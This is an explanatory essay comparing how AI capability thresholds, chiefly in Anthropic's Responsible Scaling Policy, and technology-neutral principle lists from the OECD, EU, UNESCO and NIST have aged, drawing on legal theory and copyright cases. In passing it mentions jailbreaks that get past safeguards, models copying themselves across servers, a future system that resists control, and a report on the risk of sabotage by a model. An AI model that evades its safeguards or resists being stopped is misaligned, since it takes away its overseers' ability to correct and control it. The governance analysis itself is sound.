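# How capability thresholds and technology-neutral property lists have aged as AI has changed

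## Capability thresholds, property lists and what it means for a rule to age well

AI governance relies heavily on two kinds of text, capability thresholds and property lists. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model calls for stronger safeguards. A developer who adopts one makes an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model crosses the threshold, named safeguards or a halt will follow. A property list sets out qualities that every AI system should have, such as fairness, transparency or robustness. Writers usually try to keep these lists technology-neutral, so that the wording does not depend on any particular technique or product.

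Thresholds come mainly from companies. The research nonprofit METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy based on it that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, and nine of the twelve used capability thresholds. Property lists are older and come mainly from governments. A prominent example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments, and its core is usually called the OECD AI Principles.

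AI has changed since these capability thresholds and property lists were written. How well they have aged depends a good deal on their wording, so it helps to examine one clause of each closely.

### One clause of each

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) contains a table that pairs each threshold with a response. The top row covers "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to newly invented ones. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

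In response, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, a tier in the company's ascending scale of safeguards). These include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Testers keep looking for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and security staff guard the model itself. In a further column, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it.

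Anthropic has fixed the type of weapon, the kind of person helped and the minimum safeguards, but it has left open how much help is "significant" and which tests would show it. It acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The threshold is also more technology-neutral than one might expect. It doesn't refer to chatbots, neural networks or quantities of computation, so an agent or some future design could cross it as easily as a chatbot. The safeguards are less neutral, because a classifier works only while users have to go through the company to reach the model, which is why theft of the weights is mentioned separately.

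The OECD's principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, covers every AI system throughout its life. Systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override, repair or retire it safely. The principle also calls for measures to protect the integrity of information, where technically feasible.

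The governments have fixed the scope of this principle and very little else, leaving "appropriately", "unreasonable" and "undue" undefined. The OECD's online commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, states that consumer protection laws already identify unreasonable safety risks and that governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI. Its examples of connected products are cars and home appliances. The commentary has also aged, because it still presents traceability (keeping records of data and decisions) as part of this principle, although the 2024 revision moved traceability to the principle on accountability.

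Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help a biology student get most of the way to producing a known pathogen. Anthropic's row on weapons applies directly and gives a minimum response. Principle 1.4 also applies, since the misuse is foreseeable and hardly anyone would call the risk reasonable, but it doesn't specify which safeguard would be enough. If a hospital's triage software fails on one group of patients, the principle still applies but the weapons row does not.

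### Who writes them and who can enforce them

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic calls the framework voluntary. Employees can report breaches. About once a year, the company is to commission an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were good.

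Legislators have since given the practice some legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many products. Its signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. METR quotes both provisions. The EU condition guards against ageing, because a company whose models have passed every tier must define a new one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for these laws. The laws control particular thresholds less tightly than this suggests, because companies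 still choose much of the wording, and Anthropic deals with the definitions in Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance documents.

The OECD text began with a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, unions and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. An OECD committee turned their work into a draft, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. By 2024 the text had 47 adherents, including the European Union. It does not legally bind them. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to fulfil. Principle 1.4 gains legal force only where a government writes something like it into national law.

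### Why people expect one kind to outlast the other

People usually expect capability thresholds to become outdated, because a precise clause can be wrong in more ways. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI systems, notes more generally that lawmakers often cannot anticipate technological change, so they may have to adjust what a regulation targets. It also points out that capability is only a proxy for risk, and that abilities can emerge unpredictably during training. A developer may not know that a threshold applies until the model exists.

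Anthropic's experience supports much of this. In 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It later concluded that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid". In both cases, the tests or controls became outdated faster than the description of the danger. The phrase about people with basic technical backgrounds is identical in version 2.2, from May 2025, and version 3.4.

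Generality should help a property list age well, and the OECD's members relied on it because they wanted a standard flexible enough to "stand the test of time". *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an article on the OECD's policy site, adds the political argument that countries with different laws and circumstances can each adapt non-binding principles at a pace they can manage.

A general list, however, may offer no guidance when a new danger appears. The 2019 version of principle 1.4 had no clause about stopping a system. At a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, governments discussed the risk of humans losing control of AI. The OECD (2024), in a report to its governing Council on how the principles were faring, cited that discussion as a reason to add the clause on overriding and retiring systems. Few engineers would have derived a duty to build an off switch from the 2019 text.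 A defender of that text can fairly answer that a system nobody can stop obviously poses an unreasonable safety risk, and that another of the 2019 principles already called for a "capacity for human determination", but on that reading the old words cover nearly everything.

Thresholds have a version of the same weakness, and arguably a worse one. A threshold does nothing about a danger that its authors left out. According to METR, biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common concerns in company policies, while large-scale persuasion and models that copy themselves across servers appear only in some. What precision buys in exchange is that people can see a breach. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to its policy, reports that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Nobody could be three days late with principle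 1.4. (Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, which shows what else can happen when a precise rule pinches.)

Legal theorists describe this contrast as one between rules, which fix in advance what people must do, and standards, which set an aim and leave its application to later judgment. Anthropic's clause has much in common with a standard, so the two sample clauses do not divide neatly into one rule and one standard.

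### How to tell whether a text has aged

Counting revisions is the easiest measure, but it is also easy to misread. The revision interval is the time between two versions of the same text. Anthropic replaced version 3.3 of its policy with version 3.4 after six weeks. The OECD has to review its principles within five years of their last revision and at least every ten years after that. Some of this difference has nothing to do with wording, since one company's board can approve a change in an afternoon that 47 adherents would need years to negotiate. A short interval can reflect diligent upkeep or a text that never became stable. Frequent revisions also make reports harder to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two changed thresholds among the policy changes since the previous report, so anyone comparing the two reports must first check whether their conclusions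 concern the same threshold.

Coverage lag is the time between the public arrival of a new kind of system or ability and the first version of a text that addresses it. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that its principles apply to systems that generate content, a little over eleven months after ChatGPT's public release. Someone who thinks the 2019 wording already covered chatbots would put the lag at zero. Requiring explicit coverage gives general texts longer lags, but it measures when a reader could know that the text applied.

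A text has decision force if it could still change what a developer or regulator does. Evidence of this is a choice that would probably have gone differently without the text. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do in that situation. The threshold therefore affected Anthropic's conduct before any model had crossed it. A threshold can also lose some of its force once a developer has adopted the protections it requires. Anthropic already applies the ASL-3 protections in the weapons row and promises to "maintain or improve" them, so the row now serves more to keep existing protections in place than to trigger new ones.

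The last measure is the kind of change, and here labels invite argument unless they have a test behind them. A workable test is to ask which conduct would break the old text and which would break the new one:

- A change has **clarified** a text if the same conduct breaks both versions. The OECD's replacement of "real" environments with "physical" ones, in its definition of an AI system, comes close to this.
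- It has **extended** the text if conduct that used to comply no longer does. The clause on overriding systems is an example.
- It has **removed** something if a subject has dropped out altogether. In 2025 Anthropic's weapons threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and the equivalent row now covers only chemical and biological ones.
- It has **weakened** the text if the subject remains but conduct that used to be a breach is now acceptable.

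According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. By this test, the change weakens the policy, though Anthropic may have had a good reason for it. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

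None of these measures is reliable on its own, least of all for a text that nobody has revised. In 2019 OECD governments wrote that those who build and run AI systems should be accountable for their proper functioning, in line with their roles, the context and the "state of art". In 2024 they added new paragraphs beneath that sentence and changed "state of art" to "state of the art" within it. The principle may be durable because responsibility does not depend on how a machine works, or its weak points may be undiscovered because nobody has had to decide a case with it. It is impossible to tell which from the wording, and the OECD report does not quite resolve the question. The report lists laws that fit the principle, such as the European duty to keep technical documentation, but those laws may not have been influenced by it.

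By contrast, lawmakers did use the OECD's definition of an AI system. The European Union and the Council of Europe both took the updated version into their own texts. The definition was also the first passage the OECD had to revise.

### The technical shifts that serve as tests

Four shifts in AI since 2022 have tested both capability thresholds and technology-neutral property lists. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and chatbots reached the general public. The OECD's 2019 transparency principle had covered a system's "prediction, recommendation or decision", and in 2024 the OECD added the word "content". In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such models get part of their ability from test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers, which a rule that counts only training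 computation will miss. OpenAI placed o1-preview at its "medium" risk threshold because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, as METR notes. Agents, which use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, followed in 2025 and 2026, and their risk lies in what they do as well as in what they write. In 2026 AI also took on a growing share of AI research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, cites CASRAI, a research-administration organisation, for the claim that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had changed the wording in its share-sale filing from "may imminently meet" to "has met" its own threshold for greatly accelerated AI development.

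## Before 2019: what earlier law showed about technology-neutral rules

Lawmakers had to choose between precise and general wording long before AI, when writing laws for railways, radio and the internet. Legal scholars studied when the benefits of each kind of wording outweigh its drawbacks, and why even careful drafters could not make a statute neutral between technologies they had never seen.

### Deciding now or deciding later

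Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set a speed limit in advance, whereas courts decide afterwards what counts as a reasonable speed. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, since every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable and every court has to decide. People are also more likely to follow a rule because they can easily find out what it requires. Which form takes less work overall depends largely on how often the same situation comes up.

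Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a safety rule costs $120,000 to research and write, and $1,000 to apply to each case. A standard costs $20,000 to write and $6,000 to apply to each case. The rule costs $100,000 more to write but saves $5,000 per case, so it pays for itself after 20 cases. Now suppose 100 cases arise over ten years and the technology keeps changing. Lawmakers must spend another $120,000 to rewrite the rule each time it goes out of date, but they don't have to rewrite the standard.

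| Versions of the rule in ten years | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $220,000 | $620,000 |
| 2 | $340,000 | $620,000 |
| 4 | $580,000 | $620,000 |
| 5 | $700,000 | $620,000 |
| 10 | $1,300,000 | $620,000 |

The rule is cheaper than the standard if each version lasts two and a half years, but not if it lasts only two. Heavy use can make the rule cheaper even with a new version every year. With 1,000 cases, it would then cost $2.2 million, compared with about $6 million for the standard.

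The arithmetic leaves out the damage an outdated rule does before it is replaced, which is a further argument against rules when technology changes fast. It also leaves out precedent. A standard gets cheaper to use once courts have decided a few cases, although those decisions may be a poor guide to a new technology.

### Three qualities of wording

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver divided precision into three qualities. Wording is transparent if its readers agree on what it means, accessible if they can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted.

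His example is the retirement of airline pilots. A regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the accidents they might cause would cost society more than finding and training a replacement. It could ban flying after a pilot's sixtieth birthday, a rule everyone understands but one that grounds many safe pilots. It could ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which sounds closer to the aim but means different things to different people. Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors, which might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit raises the same problem, because someone has to define who qualifies.

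The regulator adopted the real American rule, which used the sixtieth birthday, in 1959. The wording was virtually the same when Diver wrote, and Congress didn't raise the age to 65 until 2007. A very precise rule can therefore last for decades, but its survival doesn't prove that it was accurate.

Diver suggested measuring these qualities by giving a sample of readers hypothetical cases. Agreement among the readers would indicate transparency, agreement with the rule-maker's answers would indicate congruence, and the time they took would indicate accessibility. He thought such measures expensive and imperfect, but they illustrate why a rule can't be judged from its wording alone.

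He also expected large bodies whose members disagree to prefer vague formulas, because the members then have less to agree on. In his view, agencies can give their own staff vaguer instructions than they give the public, since staff share training and work under supervision. He thought licensing criteria also tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, because an official who grants a licence is forecasting something complicated.

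### What "technology-neutral" means

By the 2000s, "regulation should be technology-neutral" had become what the publisher T.M.C. Asser Press (2006) called a policy one-liner. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, surveyed the government policies that relied on this statement, then examined what it could mean. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that supporters of technology neutrality used the term in different senses. He asked whether neutrality is really as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie", and whether it achieves what legislators want from it.

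In European telecoms law, technology neutrality meant that regulators were not to impose a particular technology, because the market should decide which ones succeed (Kamecke and Koerber 2008). A policy's wording cannot settle whether it is neutral in this sense, because that depends on its economic effects. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found that people who call for technology-neutral law also hope it will treat rival technologies alike unless they differ in some relevant way, and that it will keep working as technology changes.

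These hopes can conflict. Bennett Moses notes that unsolicited faxes arguably deserve tighter restrictions than unsolicited emails, because the costs differ. A law that treats the two fairly may have to name them, and it will then become outdated as people stop using fax machines.

Her example of car brakes shows how general a rule can become. A law could require anti-lock brakes, which shuts out any other system that works as well. It could instead require cars to stop within a set distance on a wet road, which is fair to all existing brakes but not to some future car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Drafters can keep making the rule more general until it states only the ultimate aim, a duty to "act so as to preserve human life". That would cover every future vehicle, but manufacturers would be unlikely to design safer cars because of it.

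Bennett Moses therefore recommends writing a law at the level of the highest goal at which it still has practical effect. In some fields that level is very high. She expects limits on market power, for example, to work well even for unforeseen technologies. Elsewhere, a legislature can state a fairly general aim and let an expert agency write the details, because agencies usually update rules faster than legislatures do. Even at this middle level, small companies may be left guessing which equipment would meet a performance target, as Maxwell (2015) observes in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*. Some regulations address this by listing examples that would pass.

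### Four ways in which new technology causes trouble

Outdated wording is only part of the difficulty. Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems, and drafting rules in general terms helps much more with some than with others.

Sometimes people become able to do something new that needs a new law. There were no traffic laws before the wheel, for example, and drafting the older laws better would not have made them cover traffic.

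In other cases a law exists but its application is uncertain. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee disputed the fate of their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, an appeal court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property. The word "mother" caused similar difficulty. It names no technology and was clear enough for centuries, but in vitro fertilisation, which a drafter in 1800 could hardly have planned for, made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth.

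A clear law can also cover too much or too little. American disability law protected people whose impairment "limits" a major activity. The Supreme Court read the present tense strictly, so someone still healthy who lost a job because of a genetic test result might have no claim.

Finally, the reason for a law can disappear. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, stations could avoid interfering with one another only by using separate frequencies. Techniques dating from the 1940s let stations share frequencies, which weakened the main argument for giving anyone exclusive use of one. A law that permitted sharing would have been more neutral, but it would not have worked in 1927.

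### A signature that lasted and a performance right that did not

Some old wording in contract law has held up. For centuries, English and American law has required a signature on certain contracts, such as those for the sale of land. In 2001 a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email could count. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) reports that the court had little difficulty, because earlier courts had already accepted a name typed at the end of a telegram. The wording also survived because a typed name can do the same job as a handwritten one. The example is imperfect because Congress had not relied on the old wording alone. In 2000 it had passed a law confirming that electronic signatures were valid.

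The American Copyright Act of 1976 fared worse. Congress gave copyright owners control over public performances of their work by any device or process. This included devices "not yet in use or even invented", according to a congressional report cited in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016). But Congress did not make clear how to count an audience, which hardly mattered while everybody received the same signal.

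In August 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled in favour of Cablevision, a cable company that recorded programmes for customers on its own servers. The court held that the company was not transmitting to the public, because each customer watched a separate copy. A start-up called Aereo then applied the same logic to live television, streaming broadcasts over the internet through thousands of small antennas that each served one subscriber at a time. The TBA Law Blog recounts that the Second Circuit accepted this design in 2013. But Claypool, in the *Iowa Law Review*, describes how federal district courts rejected the Second Circuit's reading of the clause on transmitting to the public.

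In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Aereo had infringed a right that the Copyright Act sets out in general terms, because its service was too much like cable television. The dissenting judges called this "guilt by resemblance". Aereo then applied for the licence that lets cable companies retransmit broadcasts for a set fee. The Copyright Office turned it down because Aereo did not meet the Act's narrow definition of a cable system. Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November.

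Both sides could claim to be defending neutrality. Before the ruling, a lawyer for Aereo argued that anyone who wanted technology-neutral copyright law should want the company to win, Bloomberg BNA reported. Critics replied that the number of antennas should make no difference if the viewer gets the same programme. In *Aereo, Copyright, Technological neutrality, function v. effect*, Sag thought there was no need to stretch the concept of public performance, because Aereo had avoided one only by making thousands of copies, and copyright owners have a separate right over copying.

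The Supreme Court applied the Act's 1976 wording to an internet service without amendment, so in that respect the Act worked. But the wording lacked transparency in Diver's sense, because judges read the same clause in opposite ways, and Aereo had built its business on the reading that lost.

A law with more specific wording can lose most of its effect even if no Supreme Court case is needed to settle its meaning. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. Most copying soon moved to the internet, where the Act did not apply, so it had little effect from then on.

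Famous disputes probably make technology-neutral wording look worse than it is, because people rarely litigate when an old law plainly applies. Traffic rules covered cars with electric windows without argument. Bennett Moses's *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* makes the same point about murder, which is a crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device.

### Would more specific copyright law have done better?

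*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) criticises technology-neutral law, and Linford's reply summarises its case as four problems. First, Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply an old law to a new technology. Second, the law leaves many cases uncertain, and they stay uncertain because Congress assumes that neutral wording needs no updating. Third, results depend on how a judge looks at the technology. For example, courts found different grounds for liability in Napster, Aimster and Grokster, file-sharing services that all let users download music without paying. Fourth, the law may only appear neutral, since extending old rights to new businesses tends to protect established ones.

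Greenberg would replace the general rights with a list of covered technologies and their close equivalents. An expert agency would decide what belonged on the list. An inventor whose product was not on the list could usually operate by paying a fee, so copyright owners would receive some money but could not shut the product down.

Linford accepts much of this account of the problem but doubts the proposed solution. Judges would have to compare each new product with several categories instead of one general right, which would create more uncertain boundaries. Copyright owners might also have to wait for the agency to confirm that they had any right at all. He would prefer courts to order payment instead of a ban more often. His objections are strong, because a newcomer at the edge of a narrow category can be refused a licence, as Aereo was.

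Others have defended general wording. Duke University Libraries' *Coming clean on technological neutrality* cites fair use, the flexible exception in American copyright law, as evidence that Congress meant the law to adapt, but concedes that it often falls short. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and blames new laws for replacing older principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". The 1992 recording law fits that description, but Aereo was decided under the general wording of 1976, which still left judges divided.

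### What this predicts for AI texts

Most of this theory assumes that one body writes the rule and someone else has to obey it. Aereo had to design its equipment around the Copyright Act, whereas a company that writes its own safety policy can amend the policy. With that difference in mind, the earlier law suggests six expectations about capability thresholds and property lists:

1. The most specific parts of a text should go out of date first, as Anthropic's tests and lists of controls did. If descriptions of the dangers change just as often, the theory is wrong on this point.
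2. Property lists should need few revisions. Those they do need should fall on words that rest on an unstated fact about the technology, as "mother" and "public" did. Definitions are the obvious place to look.
3. The more general a clause is, the harder it should be to find a decision that it changed, unless a court or regulator has given it more definite content.
4. Authors of thresholds should have to add new ones for dangers they did not foresee. Authors of property lists will more often be able to argue that the old words already applied.
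5. Company thresholds should become vaguer over time. They mainly guide a company's own staff, and they work like licensing criteria, since they help to decide whether a model is safe to release. Diver expected less precision in both situations.
6. A general duty should age best when a body that can act quickly fills in the details. On its own, the duty risks having no effect, and the details risk going out of date.

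## 2019 to 2024: trustworthy AI lists before and after ChatGPT

Between 2019 and 2021, the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO each published a list of qualities that AI systems should have. The later release of ChatGPT was an early test of all three lists. If they aged as older laws have, their broad principles should have survived, and any changes should have been to wording that assumed some fact about the technology.

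### The systems the authors had in mind

The EU's list came first. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an independent group of 52 experts. They published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
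- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

None of these depends on a particular technique, but the explanations beneath them suggest what kind of system the experts had in mind. Organisations should explain a system's "decisions" in a way that suits the person concerned, auditors should be able to assess its algorithms and data, and systems should be "accurate, reliable and reproducible". All of this fits a program that scores loan applications, since an auditor can submit the same application twice and expect the same score. It fits a chatbot less well, because developers usually let chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Other parts have aged very well, such as the principle that people should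 know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

The experts also wrote a checklist, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the group presented a revised checklist in July 2020. According to the website *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the experts shortened the list, separated legal duties from recommendations, and cut back on ambiguous adjectives. Diver had similarly suggested in 1983 testing a rule's wording on a sample of readers.

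Even so, the checklist works best for a system with a known job. One question, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, is whether the organisation has defined levels of risk "in each specific use case". A company selling software that reads X-rays can answer that, but the developer of a large language model can't answer it fully because its customers choose the uses, which may range from drafting legal letters to writing bedtime stories.

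The OECD adopted its five principles six weeks after the EU experts finished. It defined an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which fits a credit score, a film suggestion or a parole assessment better than a poem written on request.

In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a much longer text, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which runs to more than 40 pages and covers topics as varied as gender and museums. Many of its examples also involve systems that sort or steer people. UNESCO opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour. It wants strict requirements for software that predicts how pupils will behave, and better public understanding of the effects of recommender systems. UNESCO also says that people should be able to learn the reasons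 for an AI-based decision that affects their rights, and put their case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. This is a sensible remedy for someone refused a benefit, but it would do little for a student whose chatbot has invented a reference.

UNESCO looked further ahead in places. It asked governments to protect freedom of expression in "automated content generation". It also asked them to study whether intellectual property law should protect works made with AI, and how AI affects the owners of works that developers use for training. ChatGPT was released a year later, and both of these intellectual property questions then became the subject of major lawsuits.

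### The OECD's definition, phrase by phrase

UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI because such a definition "would need to change over time". The OECD had defined AI, and had to change its definition four and a half years later. A committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD's Council adopted it on 8 November. An OECD post explains the edits and shows the old and new wording together.

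| Part of the definition | May 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | no mention | the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
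| How systems differ | "levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The most important change was to the objectives. In older systems, a programmer could usually write down the goal, such as predicting which borrowers would default with as few errors as possible. The OECD cites ChatGPT as an example of a system that acquired its objectives differently. The model first learned to imitate human-written text. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The model may end up with something like an aim of pleasing the user, though no programmer wrote it in.

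Removing "human-defined" took away an argument that a company could have used to avoid the principles, that people had not defined its system's objectives. That argument was open to dispute, since people had designed the training. The phrase was questionable even before chatbots. The OECD's other example is a self-driving car whose programmers tell it to obey traffic rules but never state the purpose of those rules, which is to protect lives.

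The OECD added the word "content" to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video, though it considers content technically a subset of the outputs already listed. That is easy to defend for a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On a careful reading, the 2019 definition therefore already covered ChatGPT, and the new word clarified this.

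The European Commission had already included "content" in the definition in its draft AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The OECD's addition of "such as" may prove more durable than "content", because it makes the list of outputs a set of examples. If a future system produces something that nobody would call a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision, governments will not need to amend the definition to include it.

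Language models did not make the other three changes necessary. The OECD illustrates adaptiveness with recommender systems that adjust to a person's tastes and voice recognition that adjusts to a person's voice. ChatGPT was a poor example of adaptiveness in 2023, because it ran on weights that OpenAI had fixed before release. For the clause on input, the OECD gives the example of a program that recognises objects in pictures. It replaced "real" with "physical" because a virtual environment is also real, in that a system can act in it and receive signals from it.

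The OECD hurried the definition through before finishing its five-year review of the principles, partly because the EU and Japan were each negotiating their own rules and a shared definition would help align them. Without those negotiations, the coverage lag of just over eleven months might well have been longer.

### What governments added in May 2024

The full revision followed on 3 May 2024. Four of the five principles kept their headings: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Governments renamed principle 1.2 from "Human-centred values and fairness" to "Respect for the rule ...", as Menaf (2024) reports in *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*.

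The text beneath the headings changed more. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) identifies three new provisions, two of which concern false information. Principle 1.2 now includes addressing misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, and principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information. Both add that these efforts should respect freedom of expression. They bear directly on generative AI, because a model that writes fluently in seconds makes convincing falsehoods much easier to produce. Governments had referred to democratic values in 2019, but few developers would have read that as a request to do something about fake news.

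The debate about losing control of advanced AI helped prompt the third new provision, which covers overriding, repairing or retiring AI systems. In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD nevertheless presents its principles as addressing tangible risks such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, and leaves hypothetical scenarios to its other work. The clause is worded broadly enough to fit both concerns. It would apply to a future system that resists control, and also to faulty software in a benefits office that wrongly accuses people of fraud.

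The OECD also lists several smaller additions, which cover uses outside a system's intended purpose, deliberate and accidental misuse, environmental sustainability, and cooperation with the suppliers of "AI knowledge and AI resources". This cooperation matters more when thousands of companies build products on a few developers' models, because a company may need its supplier's help to find out why its product fails. Giardini and Fritz add that the text on managing risk now mentions labour and intellectual property rights.

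It would be easy to conclude that generative AI had created all these gaps. But other authors had filled most of them years earlier:

- **Disinformation:** UNESCO asked governments in 2021 to counter it, partly by teaching people to judge what they read and watch.
- **Intellectual property:** UNESCO had raised the use of protected works for training.
- **Environment:** The EU experts included environmental well-being among their seven requirements. UNESCO wanted developers to favour methods that use less energy and data.
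- **Stopping a system:** The EU experts required a fallback plan in case something went wrong, and their checklist included a question about a stop button.

The OECD AI Principles had left these subjects out or covered them only in broad terms, and ChatGPT made the omissions harder to defend. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence was longer and needed less revision, but it mentioned so many subjects that some were bound to become important. A busy engineer is also much more likely to read five principles than 40 pages.

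The 2024 amendments weakened the transparency principle on the explanation of individual results, although Giardini and Fritz describe the changes to existing text outside principle 1.2 as minor. In 2019 governments wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge the result, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Since 2024 they have asked for this information only "where feasible and useful", so a company that cannot explain its model's reasoning could comply with the new text even if it fell short of the old one. The OECD presents its changes to this principle as clarifying what developers should disclose, and governments do now ask for more in other respects, including information about a system's capabilities and limitations.

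The new qualification is probably realistic. A bank can list the factors in a simple credit score, but nobody can explain plainly and completely why a large language model produced one sentence rather than another. The word "logic" reflected an assumption about how AI works, as "human-defined" had.

Moving text from one principle to another can also mislead anyone who measures the principles' influence. Giardini and Fritz use a database that matches 74 kinds of regulatory requirement in national AI rules to the OECD's principles. Governments moved risk management from the principle on robustness to the one on accountability, and the researchers adjusted their matching. Although no country had changed its law, accountability's share of the requirements rose by eight percentage points to 32%, and by sixteen points in Canada and the United States.

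In a review, the OECD concluded that the Recommendation "remains fully relevant" but needed updates. The committee responsible for the Recommendation wrote the review, so it was unlikely to call its own work obsolete. The verdict is still fair for the headings, but too generous for the paragraphs under them, where governments had to add new duties and loosen an old one.

### NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile

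NIST, the American government's standards agency, dealt with generative AI in a separate document. In 2020, Congress told NIST to produce voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* appeared in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT, but NIST had held workshops and collected comments on two drafts before ChatGPT's release.

In the first part of the framework, NIST describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, meaning it does its job accurately and consistently. It should be safe, and it should withstand attacks and recover from failures. Its developers should be open about it and accountable for it, and people should be able to understand how it works and what its results mean. It should also protect privacy and treat people fairly, with harmful bias kept under control. In the second part, NIST groups what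 organisations should do into four functions and divides each into smaller tasks. Organisations govern by assigning responsibility and setting policies, map the setting in which they will use a system, measure its risks, and manage those risks by deciding what to do about them.

NIST based its definition of an AI system partly on the OECD's 2019 version, but left out "human-defined" and wrote "outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". These changes avoided the main problem with the OECD's definition ten months before the OECD fixed it. The slightly looser wording covered language models, even though NIST never mentioned "content".

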